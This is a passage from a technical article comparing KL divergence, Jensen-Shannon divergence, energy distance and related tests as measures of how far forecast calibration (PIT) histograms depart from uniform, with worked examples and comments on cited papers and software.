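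Recalibration explains the difference. KL(U‖P) is the average logarithmic score lost by using P to recalibrate forecasts that were already calibrated. If P has an empty bin, recalibration gives that part of every forecast a density of zero. An outcome will eventually fall there, and that forecast will score minus infinity, which makes the average score minus infinity however good the other forecasts are.

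Empty bins are common in small samples. With 30 calibrated, independent forecasts and ten bins, at least one bin is empty 37% of the time, which makes KL(U‖P) infinite even though the forecasts are calibrated. Adding a small amount to every bar makes the result finite, but the table shows how much it depends on the amount chosen. The divergence from the histogram to uniform, KL(P‖U), makes more sense for a calibration histogram.

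The direction of the KL divergence is easy to get wrong. Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, recommend the KL divergence, among other measures, because it encourages honest forecasting. Their derivation from the logarithmic score gives the divergence from the observations to the model, but their printed formula reverses the two. In a calibration histogram, the bars are the observations and the flat line is what the forecasts imply, so their derivation also supports KL(P‖U).

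### More bins, larger values

Merging bins can never increase the KL divergence, a property information theorists call monotonicity under coarse graining, or "lumping". *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence* (2025) notes that this property holds for all f-divergences, which average some convex function of the ratio between two distributions. The KL and JS divergences are both f-divergences.

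If the true shape is smooth, the number of bins has little effect on the long-run value. The bars of the tilted histogram match the straight-line density 0.5 + x, whose exact KL divergence from uniform is 0.0428 nats. With only five bins, the divergence is 0.0410 nats.

In a real sample, though, some bars are higher than others by chance, and the logarithm counts these differences as departures from flat. On average, chance adds roughly (K − 1)/(2n) nats for n independent forecasts, as long as most bins hold several outcomes. With 1,000 forecasts drawn from the tilted density:

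| Bins | Long-run KL | Average added by chance | Ceiling, log K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0410 | 0.0020 | 1.609 |
| 10 | 0.0423 | 0.0045 | 2.303 |
| 20 | 0.0427 | 0.0095 | 2.996 |
| 100 | 0.0428 | 0.0495 | 4.605 |

With 100 bins, more than half of the measured value would come from chance. The increase does not level off as the bins get narrower. Once every PIT value has a bin to itself, the divergence is log(K/n) for n forecasts in K bins, however good the forecasts are. For 1,000 forecasts in a million bins, that is 6.9 nats. An analyst therefore has to choose a bin width or some other way of smoothing the data to calculate a KL divergence, but can calculate the Wasserstein distance directly from the sorted PIT values.

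### The link to tests of flatness

The KL divergence from uniform is, apart from a factor, the statistic of a standard test. Suppose that n independent forecasts put n_k outcomes in bin k. If outcomes fall in the bins with probabilities q₁ to q_K, the probability of these counts is proportional to the product of the terms q_k^n_k. The observed shares p_k = n_k/n make this product as large as possible. Calibration implies that every q_k is 1/K. The logarithm of the ratio between the two products is

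Σ n_k log(p_k / (1/K)) = n × KL(P‖U)

The likelihood-ratio statistic is G = 2n × KL(P‖U). For calibrated forecasts and large samples, G approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. That distribution has mean K − 1, and dividing by 2n gives the (K − 1)/(2n) in the previous section.

The more familiar chi-squared test uses squared differences instead of logarithms:

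X² = Σ (n_k − n/K)² / (n/K)

To see how the two are related, write each bar as p_k = (1 + e_k)/K, so that e_k is its relative error. The errors add up to 0. For small e, (1 + e) log(1 + e) is approximately e + e²/2. Averaging over the bins removes the first term and leaves

KL(P‖U) ≈ ½ × (1/K) Σ e_k² = X²/(2n)

so G and X² are almost equal when the histogram is nearly flat, and both depend on the squares of the deviations. For the tilted histogram, X²/n is 0.0825 and half of that is 0.0413, against an exact KL divergence of 0.0423. (The 0.0825 matches this histogram's Wasserstein distance only because of the slope chosen for the example.)

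With 1,000 forecasts, the tilted histogram gives G = 84.7 and X² = 82.5. If the forecasts were calibrated, each statistic would exceed 16.9 only 5% of the time, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the tilt. With 100 forecasts and the same histogram shape, the statistics are 8.5 and 8.25, slightly below the average of 9 for calibrated forecasts.

Brettin and Zanna (2026) use the chi-squared form in *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks*. They train networks to predict 19 evenly spaced quantiles of quantities such as the daily maximum temperature at a weather station. The quantiles divide the PIT values into 20 bins, and their measure of miscalibration, D, is the root-mean-square difference between each bin's share and 1/20. They compare D with the size that chance alone would produce, which is √((1 − 1/B)/(nB)) for n test days and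 B bins. For a station with 1,095 test days, the minimum they accept, the chance value is 0.0066, or about 13% of the height of a bar.

D is another form of the chi-squared statistic, since X² = nB²D². The paper prints B³ instead of B², which contradicts the paper's own expression for the size of D under chance. With 20 bins, the printed formula makes the statistic 20 times too large, so the test will reject even perfectly calibrated forecasts.

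The paper on the rainfall model SimCast-S2S reports X² itself, over all grid points and forecast dates. SimCast-S2S and the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) both produce U-shaped histograms, so their forecasts are too narrow. ECMWF's histogram is flatter for the whole globe, mainly because of its better results outside the tropics, while SimCast-S2S's is flatter in the tropics. The paper warns that the comparison is uneven because ECMWF's forecasts benefit from statistical corrections and SimCast-S2S's do not.

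Comparing two models over the same region by X² is reasonable, but comparing regions is harder because X², as the paper defines it, grows in proportion to the number of PIT values, n. A histogram with the same proportions in each bin, from a region with twice as many grid points, would have twice the X². The paper takes the nearly constant X² of SimCast-S2S as a sign that its spread is equally good everywhere, without accounting for this. Dividing X² by n would remove the dependence on sample size, but the usual significance levels would still not be valid because rainfall at neighbouring grid points is far from independent.

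### The Jensen-Shannon divergence

The JS divergence avoids both the choice of direction and the infinite values by comparing each distribution with a mixture of the two. The mixture M has bars halfway between those of the histogram and the flat line, (p_k + 1/K)/2, and

JS(P, U) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(U‖M)

For the tilted histogram, the bars of M rise from 0.0775 to 0.1225. The two KL divergences are 0.0111 and 0.0105, and their average is 0.0108 nats.

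The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric, because exchanging P and U leaves the formula unchanged. Empty bins don't cause division by zero, because every bar of M is at least half as high as the flat line. M is also at least half of P in every bin, so the ratio p_k/m_k is never more than 2, and neither is the corresponding ratio for U. Both KL divergences are therefore at most log 2, and so is their average.

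For nearly flat histograms, the JS divergence is about a quarter of the KL divergence, as it is here. This is because M is half as far from each distribution as they are from each other, and the divergence depends on the square of that distance.

There is also a formula in terms of entropy:

JS(P, U) = H(M) − ½ [H(P) + H(U)]

In the example, the mixture has an entropy of 2.2922 and the other two distributions have an average entropy of 2.2814, so the difference is again 0.0108. Entropy is a concave function, so by Jensen's inequality a mixture always has at least the average entropy of its parts. The name "Jensen-Shannon" comes from this inequality and from Shannon entropy, the type of entropy used here.

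The older name, "information radius", goes back to Robin Sibson's work of 1969, as Nielsen points out. Sibson looked for a single distribution C that is as close as possible to all the members of a set, in the sense of having the smallest average KL divergence from them to C. For two distributions with equal weights, one can rearrange the logarithms to get

½ KL(P‖C) + ½ KL(U‖C) = JS(P, U) + KL(M‖C)

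The last term is zero when C is the mixture and positive otherwise. The mixture is therefore the distribution to which P and U have the smallest average divergence, and the JS divergence is that average. Setting C = U gives JS(P, U) = ½ KL(P‖U) − KL(M‖U), which is quick to calculate. Because KL(M‖U) is never negative, the JS divergence is at most half the KL divergence from the histogram to uniform.

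Lin (1991), in *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy*, later arrived at the measure and named it the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Lin stresses in the abstract that it does not require absolute continuity, the condition that one distribution has no probability where the other has none. Lin also proved bounds that connect it to the variational distance (in one common definition, half the sum of the absolute differences between the bars) and to the probability of misclassifying an observation.

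*Comparing cosmic web classifiers using information theory* (2016), a cosmology paper, describes an interpretation of the JS divergence that clarifies its link to classification. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, draws a PIT value from the histogram if it lands heads and from the uniform distribution if it lands tails, and reveals only the value. The JS divergence is the average amount of information that the value gives about the coin. A coin toss contains one bit, or log 2 nats, so the divergence cannot be larger. For the tilted histogram, the information is 0.016 bits. The best strategy, guessing heads whenever the value is above 0.5, succeeds 56.25% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from blind guessing.

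### A ceiling that calibration histograms never reach

Two distributions reach the limit of log 2 = 0.693 only if they do not overlap at all. The uniform distribution has some probability in every bin, so every histogram overlaps with it. The worst case is a histogram with everything in one bin. With ten bins, the mixture then has one bar of 0.55 and nine of 0.05, and

KL(P‖M) = log(1/0.55) = 0.598

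KL(U‖M) = 0.1 × log(0.1/0.55) + 0.9 × log(0.1/0.05) = 0.453

With ten bins, the average is only 0.526 nats. This maximum rises to 0.593 with 20 bins and 0.665 with 100, approaching log 2 as the single occupied bin gets narrower. If a score were calculated by dividing the JS divergence by log 2 and subtracting the result from 1, the worst possible forecasts would get 0.24 with ten bins instead of 0.

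### The square root is a metric

Neither divergence satisfies the triangle inequality. Suppose all PIT values fall in the lower half of a two-bin histogram one month and in the upper half the next. The JS divergence between the two months is 0.693, but the divergence between each month and the uniform distribution is 0.216, and these sum to only 0.432.

The square root of the JS divergence satisfies the triangle inequality. The direct distance becomes 0.833 and the detour 0.929. In *A new metric for probability distributions*, Endres and Schindelin (2003) introduced a metric equal to this square root up to a constant factor, and noted that the square root of the chi-squared distance approximates it for similar distributions. Because the triangle inequality holds, an analyst can combine changes from month to month, as with the Wasserstein distance.

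The two versions have similar names. Kanazawa and Gupta (2022), in *Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification with a Single Deterministic Neural Network*, use "Jensen-Shannon distance" for the square root and "Jensen-Shannon divergence" for the quantity under the root. They also use logarithms to base 2, which changes the divergence's upper limit from log 2 to 1. The tilted histogram has a JS divergence of 0.0108 nats but a base-2 JS distance of 0.125, so a reader who confused the two would think the forecasts were more than ten times worse.

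### Why the order of the bars makes no difference

Both divergences are sums with one term per bin, and each term depends only on the height of that bar, so rearranging the bars doesn't change either sum. The ten heights in the example histograms can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, all with the same KL divergence from uniform and the same JS divergence from uniform.

| Histogram | KL, ten bins | JS, ten bins | KL, five bins | W1 |
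|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted | 0.0423 | 0.0108 | 0.0410 | 0.0825 |
| U-shaped | 0.0423 | 0.0108 | 0.0381 | 0.0414 |
| Alternating | 0.0423 | 0.0108 | 0 | 0.0125 |

The equality in the second and third columns depends on the choice of bins. Merging the bins in pairs changes the tilted and U-shaped histograms little, because their neighbouring bars have similar heights, but it removes the alternating pattern completely.

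The wavy density 1 + sin(2πkx) from the previous section shows the same behaviour without bins. Adding waves brings its Wasserstein distance from uniform closer to 0, but its KL divergence is 1 − log 2 = 0.307 nats for any whole number of waves.

Ignoring the order of the bars is a defect for most calibration histograms. The usual faults, bias and errors of width, raise or lower whole groups of neighbouring bars. A measure that ignores order cannot distinguish these patterns from a random scatter of the same heights, and in a small sample it can miss them. With 100 forecasts, the chi-squared test shows no significant departure from uniform in the tilted histogram. Yet the mean PIT value is 0.5825, while calibrated forecasts would have a mean of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.029. A difference of 2.9 standard errors would occur by chance less than once in 200 samples. The chi-squared test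 misses the bias because it tests for every possible pattern of bars at once, and most of those patterns are unrelated to bias.

Ignoring positions can also be an advantage. Nielsen describes f-divergences as invariant, meaning that relabelling the axis does not change them. Some forecasters convert PIT values into points of a standard normal distribution, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.975 becomes 1.96. If the bin edges move with the values, this conversion leaves the KL and JS divergences unchanged but alters the Wasserstein distance, because it stretches the tails. A forecaster who has no reason to treat a step from 0.5 to 0.6 as equal to one from 0.89 to 0.99 may prefer a measure that does not depend on step size.

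Because these divergences don't depend on the bars' positions, they also help with faults that are severe but confined to a small part of the histogram, such as the spikes near simple fractions in the wind-speed study. The insurer from the earlier example has losses that exceed the 99th percentile of the forecasts 2% of the time, because outcomes that should have fallen just below that percentile fall above it. In a histogram with 100 bins, the last bar is 0.02, the one before it is empty and the rest are 0.01. The KL divergence from uniform is 0.02 × log 2 = 0.0139 nats, about a third of the value for the tilted histogram. The Wasserstein distance is 0.0001, less than 1/800 of the tilted histogram's.

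The insurer would see this only with narrow bins. In a ten-bin histogram, both affected bars fall in the top bin, the excess and the shortfall cancel, and the KL divergence is 0. But with 100 bins and 1,000 forecasts, chance alone produces about 0.05 nats on average, more than three times the value the insurer is looking for. An insurer that already knows which threshold matters would do better to count the losses above it. In 1,000 forecasts it would find about 20 instead of the expected 10, an excess of roughly three standard deviations.

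## Energy distance: squared differences between cumulative distributions

Energy distance depends on the order of the bars in a calibration histogram, like the Wasserstein distance but unlike the Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon divergences. In one dimension, it is twice the integral of the squared difference between two cumulative distribution functions. Its general definition uses average distances between random draws, so it also works in several dimensions.

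### Distances between random draws

Let X and X′ be independent draws from one distribution, and Y and Y′ independent draws from another. The energy distance between the two distributions is

2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

E|X − Y| is the average distance between a draw from one distribution and a draw from the other. E|X − X′| and E|Y − Y′| are the average distances between two draws from the same distribution, so they measure how spread out each distribution is. If the distributions are identical, all three averages are equal and the energy distance is 0.

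For a calibration histogram, X is a PIT value and Y is uniform between 0 and 1. Two uniform draws are 1/3 apart on average. In the tilted histogram, two PIT values are 0.3169 apart on average, because they cluster towards the upper end. A PIT value and a uniform draw are 0.3333 apart on average. The energy distance is therefore 2 × 0.3333 − 0.3169 − 0.3333 = 0.0164.

E|X − Y| alone would be a poor measure, because it would be lower if every PIT value were exactly 0.5 (0.25) than for a perfectly flat histogram (0.3333). The energy distance corrects this by subtracting the two spreads, which gives 0 for the flat histogram and 0.1667 for the one with every value at 0.5.

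Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *Energy statistics*, trace the idea to lectures that Székely gave in the mid-1980s in Budapest, the Soviet Union and the United States. The name comes from Newton's gravitational potential energy, and they compare observations to heavenly bodies with a statistical potential energy that is zero only when the hypothesis being tested is true. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) also credits Baringhaus and Franz, who introduced the measure independently in 2004.

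The definition uses plain distances because, as Székely and Rizzo show, squared distances such as E|X − Y|² would reduce the formula to twice the squared difference between the two means. The U-shaped histogram, whose mean PIT value is 0.4875, would then score just 0.0003.

### Why the squared CDF difference appears

The distance between two numbers is the length of the stretch of points t that separate them. If X has CDF F and Y has CDF G, a point t separates X from Y with probability F(1 − G) + G(1 − F), where both CDFs are taken at t. Adding up these probabilities over all t gives E|X − Y|. In the same way, E|X − X′| is the integral of 2F(1 − F), and E|Y − Y′| is the integral of 2G(1 − G). Inside the integral, the energy distance becomes

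2[F(1 − G) + G(1 − F)] − 2F(1 − F) − 2G(1 − G) = 2(F − G)²

For a calibration histogram with CDF F_P, this means that

energy distance = 2 ∫₀¹ (F_P(t) − t)² dt

One can calculate this from the running differences in the Wasserstein section. For the tilted histogram they are −0.045, −0.080, −0.105 and so on. Their squares add up to 0.0833, and dividing by 10 and doubling gives 0.0167. This is slightly too high because the CDF difference is a straight line within each bin, so its average square is less than the average of the squares at the two ends. If the difference goes from a to b within a bin, its average square is (a² + ab + b²)/3, which gives the exact value of 0.0164. The error of 0.0003 is the same for all three example histograms because it depends only on the heights of the bars.

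Histograms are again optional. With n PIT values sorted from smallest to largest, z₁ to z_n, the exact energy distance from uniform is

(2/n) Σ (z_i − (i − ½)/n)² + 1/(6n²)

The gaps inside the sum are the same as those in the rank formula for W1. For the three temperature forecasts they were 0.142, 0.150 and 0.100, so the energy distance is 0.054.

### Two conventions that change the number

The name "energy distance" is used for two quantities, one the square root of the other. Székely and Rizzo used it for the formula above. Three years later, Rizzo and Székely (2016), in *Energy distance*, gave the name to the square root and called the original quantity the squared energy distance. SciPy's *energy_distance* function also returns the square root. *Neural Generative Distributional Regression* (2026) calls the original quantity the energy distance but writes it as E².

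Sources also differ on whether to include the factor of 2. Harald Cramér used the integral without it in 1928, and Thorarinsdottir and colleagues call that version the integrated quadratic distance. *Energy distance and evolution problems* (2025) gives the one-dimensional energy distance as twice the Cramér distance, while *From Kinetic Theory to AI* (2025) treats the two as the same.

| Formula | Names in use | Tilted histogram |
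|---|---|---|
| ∫ (F − G)² | Cramér distance, integrated quadratic distance | 0.0082 |
| 2 ∫ (F − G)² | energy distance, squared energy distance | 0.0164 |
| √(2 ∫ (F − G)²) | energy distance | 0.128 |

The largest number in the table is almost 16 times the smallest, so readers can't interpret a reported value without knowing which formula produced it. Here, "energy distance" means the version with the factor of 2 and without the square root.

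As with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, only the square root of the energy distance satisfies the triangle inequality. If all PIT values fall in the lower half of the histogram one month and in the upper half the next, spread evenly within each half, the energy distance between the months is 2/3, which is more than the sum of their distances from uniform, 1/6 each. After taking square roots, the distance between the months is 0.816, which equals the sum of their distances from uniform, 0.408 each.

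SciPy treats its inputs as point masses and takes the values and their weights as separate arguments. To compare the tilted histogram with a flat one, the user passes the bin centres as values and the bar heights as weights, which gives 0.129. It is easy to pass the heights as values by mistake. The function would then compare a list of numbers between 0.055 and 0.145 with a list of 0.1s, and the result would be the same for all three example histograms.

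### Large gaps count for more than in W1

The Wasserstein distance W1 integrates the absolute difference between CDFs, while the energy distance integrates the squared difference. Squaring gives more weight to a large gap in one part of the histogram than to a small gap over a wider part, even if both gaps have the same area.

In a uniform histogram with ten bins, moving 0.05 of the probability from the first bin to the tenth opens a gap of 0.05 between the CDFs across most of the histogram. Moving 0.09 from the third bin to the eighth opens a gap of 0.09 over a shorter stretch. W1 is 0.045 in both cases, but the energy distance is 0.0043 for the first move and 0.0076 for the second. Roughly, moving an amount m over a distance L contributes mL to W1 and 2m²L to the energy distance. Doubling either the amount or the distance therefore doubles the contribution to W1, whereas the contribution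 to the energy distance roughly doubles with the distance but quadruples with the amount.

Each measure limits the other. The interval from 0 to 1 has length 1, so W1 is the average gap between the CDFs and half the energy distance is the average squared gap. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, because the difference between them is a variance. Hence

W1 ≤ √(energy distance / 2)

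The two sides would be equal only if the gap had the same size everywhere. They are fairly close for the smooth histograms:

| Histogram | W1 | √(energy distance / 2) | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted | 0.0825 | 0.0905 | 0.0164 |
| U-shaped | 0.0414 | 0.0464 | 0.0043 |
| Alternating | 0.0125 | 0.0166 | 0.0006 |

The histograms are in the same order in every column, but the energy distance exaggerates the contrasts between them. The tilted histogram is twice as far from uniform as the U-shaped one by W1 and almost four times as far by energy distance. Most of this increase comes from squaring the differences between the cumulative distributions, which also affects how the measure behaves when the histogram is almost flat.

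Energy distance is close to zero for fine patterns. The wavy density 1 + sin(2πkx) has an energy distance of 0.076/k² from uniform, so going from one wave to ten divides the energy distance by 100 but W1 by only 10. Energy distance is also an even worse choice than W1 for the insurer whose losses exceed the 99th percentile twice as often as they should. Its value there is about 0.0000013, or 1/12,000 of its value for the tilted histogram.

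### The continuous ranked probability score

Forecasters often use half an energy distance without calling it that. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges a single forecast by its single outcome. For a forecast with CDF F and an outcome y, it is the integral of the squared difference between F and a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at y. This can also be written as

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

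where X and X′ are draws from the forecast. As Kanazawa and Gupta point out, this is half the energy distance between the forecast and a distribution with all its probability at y. Lower scores are better. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is simply its absolute error.

The temperature forecast with mean 20 and standard deviation 2 had an outcome of 23 degrees. Its CRPS is 1.99 degrees, compared with 3 degrees for a forecast of exactly 20. The CRPS here compares one forecast with one outcome. The energy distance of a calibration histogram compares the PIT values of many forecasts with the uniform distribution, and has no physical unit.

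If outcomes follow G but the forecaster always issues F, the average CRPS is higher than for a forecast of G by ∫ (F − G)². Thorarinsdottir and colleagues derive this result, and it is why they recommend the integrated quadratic distance alongside the KL divergence. For the tilted histogram, one can treat the uniform distribution as a forecast of the next PIT value. Its average CRPS is 0.1667, compared with 0.1585 for a forecast that uses the tilted bars. The difference of 0.0082 is half the energy distance.

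This resembles the link between KL divergence and the logarithmic score, but it is less useful. The gain of 0.0423 nats from recalibrating the tilted forecasts applies to temperatures and sales as well as to PIT values, whereas the figure of 0.0082 applies only on the PIT scale. The same step in probability may correspond to half a degree in the middle of a forecast and several degrees in its tail.

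The two forms of the CRPS also differ in how much time and memory they need. NVIDIA's *PhysicsNeMo Metrics*, the documentation of measures in a machine-learning library for physics, describes both. The version based on distances between all pairs takes time proportional to the square of the number of simulated outcomes and can need a lot of memory. The version based on the CDF only has to sort the outcomes.

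### The Cramér-von Mises test

The Cramér-von Mises test checks whether a sample comes from a given distribution. Székely and Rizzo explain that Cramér's original integral had a drawback for testing, because the threshold for significance depended on the distribution under test. Statisticians fixed this by replacing dx with dF(x), which weights each point by its probability under that distribution. For PIT values, the distribution under test is uniform, so the two integrals are equal. The Cramér-von Mises statistic for n PIT values is therefore n/2 times their energy distance from uniform.

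For calibrated, independent forecasts, the statistic averages 1/6, and in large samples it exceeds 0.461 only 5% of the time and 0.743 only 1% of the time. With 100 forecasts and the shape of the tilted histogram, it is about 0.82, so the test detects a bias that the chi-squared test missed with the same number of forecasts. The statistic picks up this bias because it adds up small surpluses in neighbouring bars.

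It is less sensitive to errors of width. The U-shaped histogram, with the same bar heights and the same 100 forecasts, gives only about 0.22. This fits a result by Li (2018), reported in *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), that under some assumptions the energy test has more power against differences in location than in scale. The Anderson-Darling test is a common alternative when the tails matter. It divides the squared gap at each point t by t(1 − t), so a gap at the 99th percentile gets about 25 times as much weight as one at the median.

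### The extremes, and a score that never exceeds 1

If every PIT value equals a, the distance between any two PIT values is 0 and the energy distance from uniform is ⅔ × [a³ + (1 − a)³]. This is largest when a is 0 or 1, where it equals ⅔, the maximum for any histogram.

| PIT values | Energy distance | Its square root | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at one end | 2/3 | 0.816 | 1/2 |
| All in the middle | 1/6 | 0.408 | 1/4 |
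| Half at each end | 1/6 | 0.408 | 1/4 |

The last row describes forecasters who issue a single number as if it were certain and are too high half the time and too low the other half, so every PIT value is 0 or 1. The most extreme bias, with every PIT value at the same end, has four times the energy distance of this row but only twice the W1.

Rizzo and Székely suggest dividing the energy distance by 2E|X − Y|, which puts it between 0 and 1. This does not work well for calibration, because the result reaches 1 only if neither distribution has any spread, and the uniform distribution always has some. Even when every PIT value is 0, the result is only 2/3.

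The "rank probability score" in NVIDIA's PhysicsNeMo library uses a better divisor. According to *Source code for physicsnemo.metrics.general.calibration*, the function puts the PIT values, which it calls ranks, into ten bins. It then adds up the squared CDF differences at the right-hand edges and divides by the same sum for a histogram with everything in the first bin. A flat histogram scores 0, and one with everything in the first or last bin scores 1. The divisor is 2.85, so the tilted histogram scores 0.0833/2.85 = 0.029.

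As the number of bins grows, the score approaches 3 ∫ (F_P(t) − t)² dt, which is 1.5 times the energy distance. One description in the code gives this formula, but the public function's description omits the 3, so its readers would expect a maximum of 1/3 instead of 1. The number of bins also matters a little, since the worst-case average squared difference is 0.285 with ten bins and 0.333 in the limit.

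Like the KL divergence divided by log K, this score makes the tilted histogram look almost perfect. Its square root, 0.17, is probably a fairer description, and is close to the 0.165 from doubling W1, as Wadsworth and Niemi do.

### Several quantities at once

For a single calibration histogram, the energy distance has little practical advantage over W1, since both are quick to compute. When a forecast covers several quantities, the area between two CDFs no longer gives W1, and computing it requires a search for the transport plan that moves probability the least average distance. *The Earth Mover's Pinball Loss* (2021) describes this calculation as difficult outside the one-dimensional case. The energy distance keeps the same definition and needs only averages of the straight-line distances between pairs of points.

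Suppose a forecaster treats the temperatures in two neighbouring towns as independent when they always rise and fall together. Each town's histogram may be perfectly flat, but the pairs of PIT values all lie on the diagonal of the unit square, whereas correct forecasts would spread them evenly over it. The average distance is 0.521 between two points in the square, 0.471 between two points on the diagonal, and 0.518 between a point in the square and one on the diagonal. These averages give an energy distance of about 0.04, which reveals a fault that neither histogram shows.

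Squared differences between joint CDFs would also reveal a difference between two distributions, but Székely and Rizzo object that rotating the axes changes this measure. The energy distance stays the same under rotation and is still zero only for identical distributions.

*Energy Balancing of Covariate Distributions* (Huling and Mak, 2022) uses these properties in medical studies without random assignment, where treated and untreated patients may differ in age and health, among other things. The method weights patients to minimize the energy distance between each group and the full sample. It has no tuning parameters, and it often balances the averages of 50 to 100 patient characteristics better than the usual approach, which models each patient's probability of treatment.

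Kanazawa and Gupta train a neural network with the energy score, a multidimensional version of the CRPS. The network generates several possible outcomes for each case. The loss is their average distance from the actual outcome minus half their average distance from each other, so training moves them towards the actual outcome without letting them collapse into a single point.

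## How the measures behave when the histogram is almost flat

W1 is linear around zero, the value for a perfectly flat histogram, and the KL and JS divergences are not. This makes small values of W1 easier to read. Wick and colleagues also consider W1 more sensitive to small deviations for this reason, but linearity does not help detect a small fault. Detection depends on the shape of the fault and on how much each measure varies by chance.

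### One linear measure and three quadratic ones

One can write the density of the PIT values as 1 + εh(u), where h is the shape of the departure from uniform and ε is its size. Surpluses and shortfalls of probability must cancel, so h averages 0 over the interval. Let H(t) be the integral of h from 0 to t. The CDF of the PIT values is then t + εH(t), and its gap from the uniform CDF is εH(t). Putting this gap into the formulas for W1 and the energy distance gives

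W1 = ε ∫|H|

energy distance = 2ε² ∫H²

where the integrals run from 0 to 1. Both formulas are exact. For small ε, the approximation that linked the KL divergence to the chi-squared statistic applies here too, and the JS divergence is again about a quarter of the KL divergence:

KL ≈ (ε²/2) ∫h²

JS ≈ (ε²/8) ∫h²

If ε falls by a factor of ten, W1 also falls by a factor of ten, while the other three measures fall by a factor of about a hundred. For example, one can flatten the tilted histogram until its bars run from 0.0955 to 0.1045 instead of from 0.055 to 0.145:

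| Measure | Tilted histogram | A tenth of the tilt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 0.0825 | 0.00825 | 10 |
| KL divergence | 0.0423 | 0.00041 | 103 |
| JS divergence | 0.0108 | 0.00010 | 105 |
| Energy distance | 0.0164 | 0.00016 | 100 |
| Square root of KL | 0.206 | 0.0203 | 10.1 |
| Square root of JS | 0.104 | 0.0102 | 10.2 |
| Square root of energy distance | 0.128 | 0.0128 | 10 |

The first two rows support what Wick and colleagues write. As the histogram gets closer to flat, the ratio of W1 to the KL divergence grows without limit.

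This means little, as the last three rows show. Taking a square root makes each of the other measures linear too, exactly for the energy distance and approximately for the two divergences. The root never changes which of two histograms scores as further from flat, because the larger number has the larger root. It doesn't change the result of a significance test either. A test that rejects calibration when the KL divergence exceeds 0.01 rejects the same samples as one that rejects it when the root exceeds 0.1.

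Linearity makes W1 easier to interpret than the raw KL divergence. Suppose that the outcomes are normal with standard deviation 1 and that a forecaster whose forecasts have the right width reduces their bias from 0.3 to 0.03. W1 falls from 0.084 to 0.0085, about the same tenfold drop as the bias. The KL divergence falls a hundredfold, from 0.045 to 0.00045, and a reader could easily take both values for zero. For this fault, however, the KL divergence is exactly b²/2, where b is the bias in standard deviations, so the square root of twice the divergence equals the size of the bias and is even easier to read than W1.

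The choice between a measure and its square root matters when someone averages over several groups of forecasts. Suppose the square roots of the KL divergence for two shops are 0.1 and 0.3 under one model and 0.21 and 0.21 under another. The first model has the lower average root (0.20 against 0.21) but the higher average divergence (0.050 against 0.044), because squaring gives more weight to the shop with worse calibration.

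Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2020), in *Wasserstein Dropout*, also favour W1 because it grows linearly, but they are concerned with large errors. They divide each forecast error by the forecast standard deviation and measure the W1 distance between the results and a standard normal distribution. This distance keeps growing as the forecasts get worse. They compare it with a calibration error that levels off, the sum of the absolute differences between the bars and a flat histogram. The W1 of a calibration histogram levels off too, because PIT values cannot leave the interval from 0 to 1. Normal forecasts that are three standard deviations too low have a W1 of 0.483, and doubling the error only raises it to 0.500. So their argument doesn't apply to the W1 that Wick and colleagues use.

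### Where the measures disagree

The expansions also reveal a difference that no square root can remove. The KL and JS divergences depend on h, the heights of the bars, while W1 and the energy distance depend on H, the surplus that accumulates from left to right. The table adds a version of the tilted histogram with half the tilt to the three example histograms:

| Histogram | W1 | KL | JS | Energy distance |
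|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted | 0.0825 | 0.0423 | 0.0108 | 0.0164 |
| U-shaped | 0.0414 | 0.0423 | 0.0108 | 0.0043 |
| Alternating | 0.0125 | 0.0423 | 0.0108 | 0.00055 |
| Tilted, half as steep | 0.0413 | 0.0104 | 0.0026 | 0.0041 |

The half-tilted histogram's KL divergence from uniform is about a quarter of the alternating histogram's, but its W1 distance is more than three times as large. Compared with the U-shaped histogram, it has almost the same W1 distance but a much smaller KL divergence. Whether W1 is more sensitive than the KL divergence therefore depends on the type of fault, however small the fault is.

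### Ripples and spikes

A density with j regular waves, 1 + ε cos(2πju), shows how the disagreement depends on the fineness of the pattern. With one wave the density is high at both ends and low in the middle, as when forecasts are too narrow. Integrating the cosine gives H(t) = sin(2πjt)/(2πj), and the average absolute value of a sine is 2/π. Hence

W1 = ε/(π²j)

energy distance = ε²/(4π²j²)

KL ≈ ε²/4 and JS ≈ ε²/16

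The number of waves appears only in the first two formulas. With ε = 0.4, so that the density varies between 0.6 and 1.4:

| Waves | W1 | Energy distance | KL | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0405 | 0.0041 | 0.0408 | 0.0104 |
| 2 | 0.0203 | 0.0010 | 0.0408 | 0.0104 |
| 5 | 0.0081 | 0.00016 | 0.0408 | 0.0104 |
| 20 | 0.0020 | 0.00001 | 0.0408 | 0.0104 |

(The sine waves in the earlier sections had a W1 larger by a factor of π/2 for the same ε. A sine starts with a surplus that the rest of the wave only cancels, so H never changes sign.)

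The constant KL divergence in the table is calculated from the density, and a histogram may not show it. With ten bins and five of these waves, every bin contains half a wave that averages to zero, so all ten bars are 0.1 and the histogram's KL divergence is 0. W1 calculated from the individual PIT values would still be 0.0081.

Narrow spikes have a similar effect. Suppose 1% of outcomes fall almost exactly at the forecast median and the rest are uniform, perhaps because a sensor sometimes repeats the forecast. Making the distribution uniform means moving 0.01 of the probability an average distance of 0.25, so W1 is 0.0025 however narrow the spike is. The energy distance is 0.00002. The KL divergence is 0.016 if the spike is 0.001 wide and 0.082 if it is a millionth wide, and it grows without limit as the spike narrows. The JS divergence also grows, but it approaches a limit of 0.0035.

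This spike is harmless for most users of forecasts. But it could also be the clearest sign of a data error, and an analyst who looks only at W1 would probably miss it.

### How large W1 can be for a given KL divergence

W1 can be much smaller than the KL divergence would suggest, but it can't be much larger. For any distribution of PIT values,

W1 ≤ √(KL/6)

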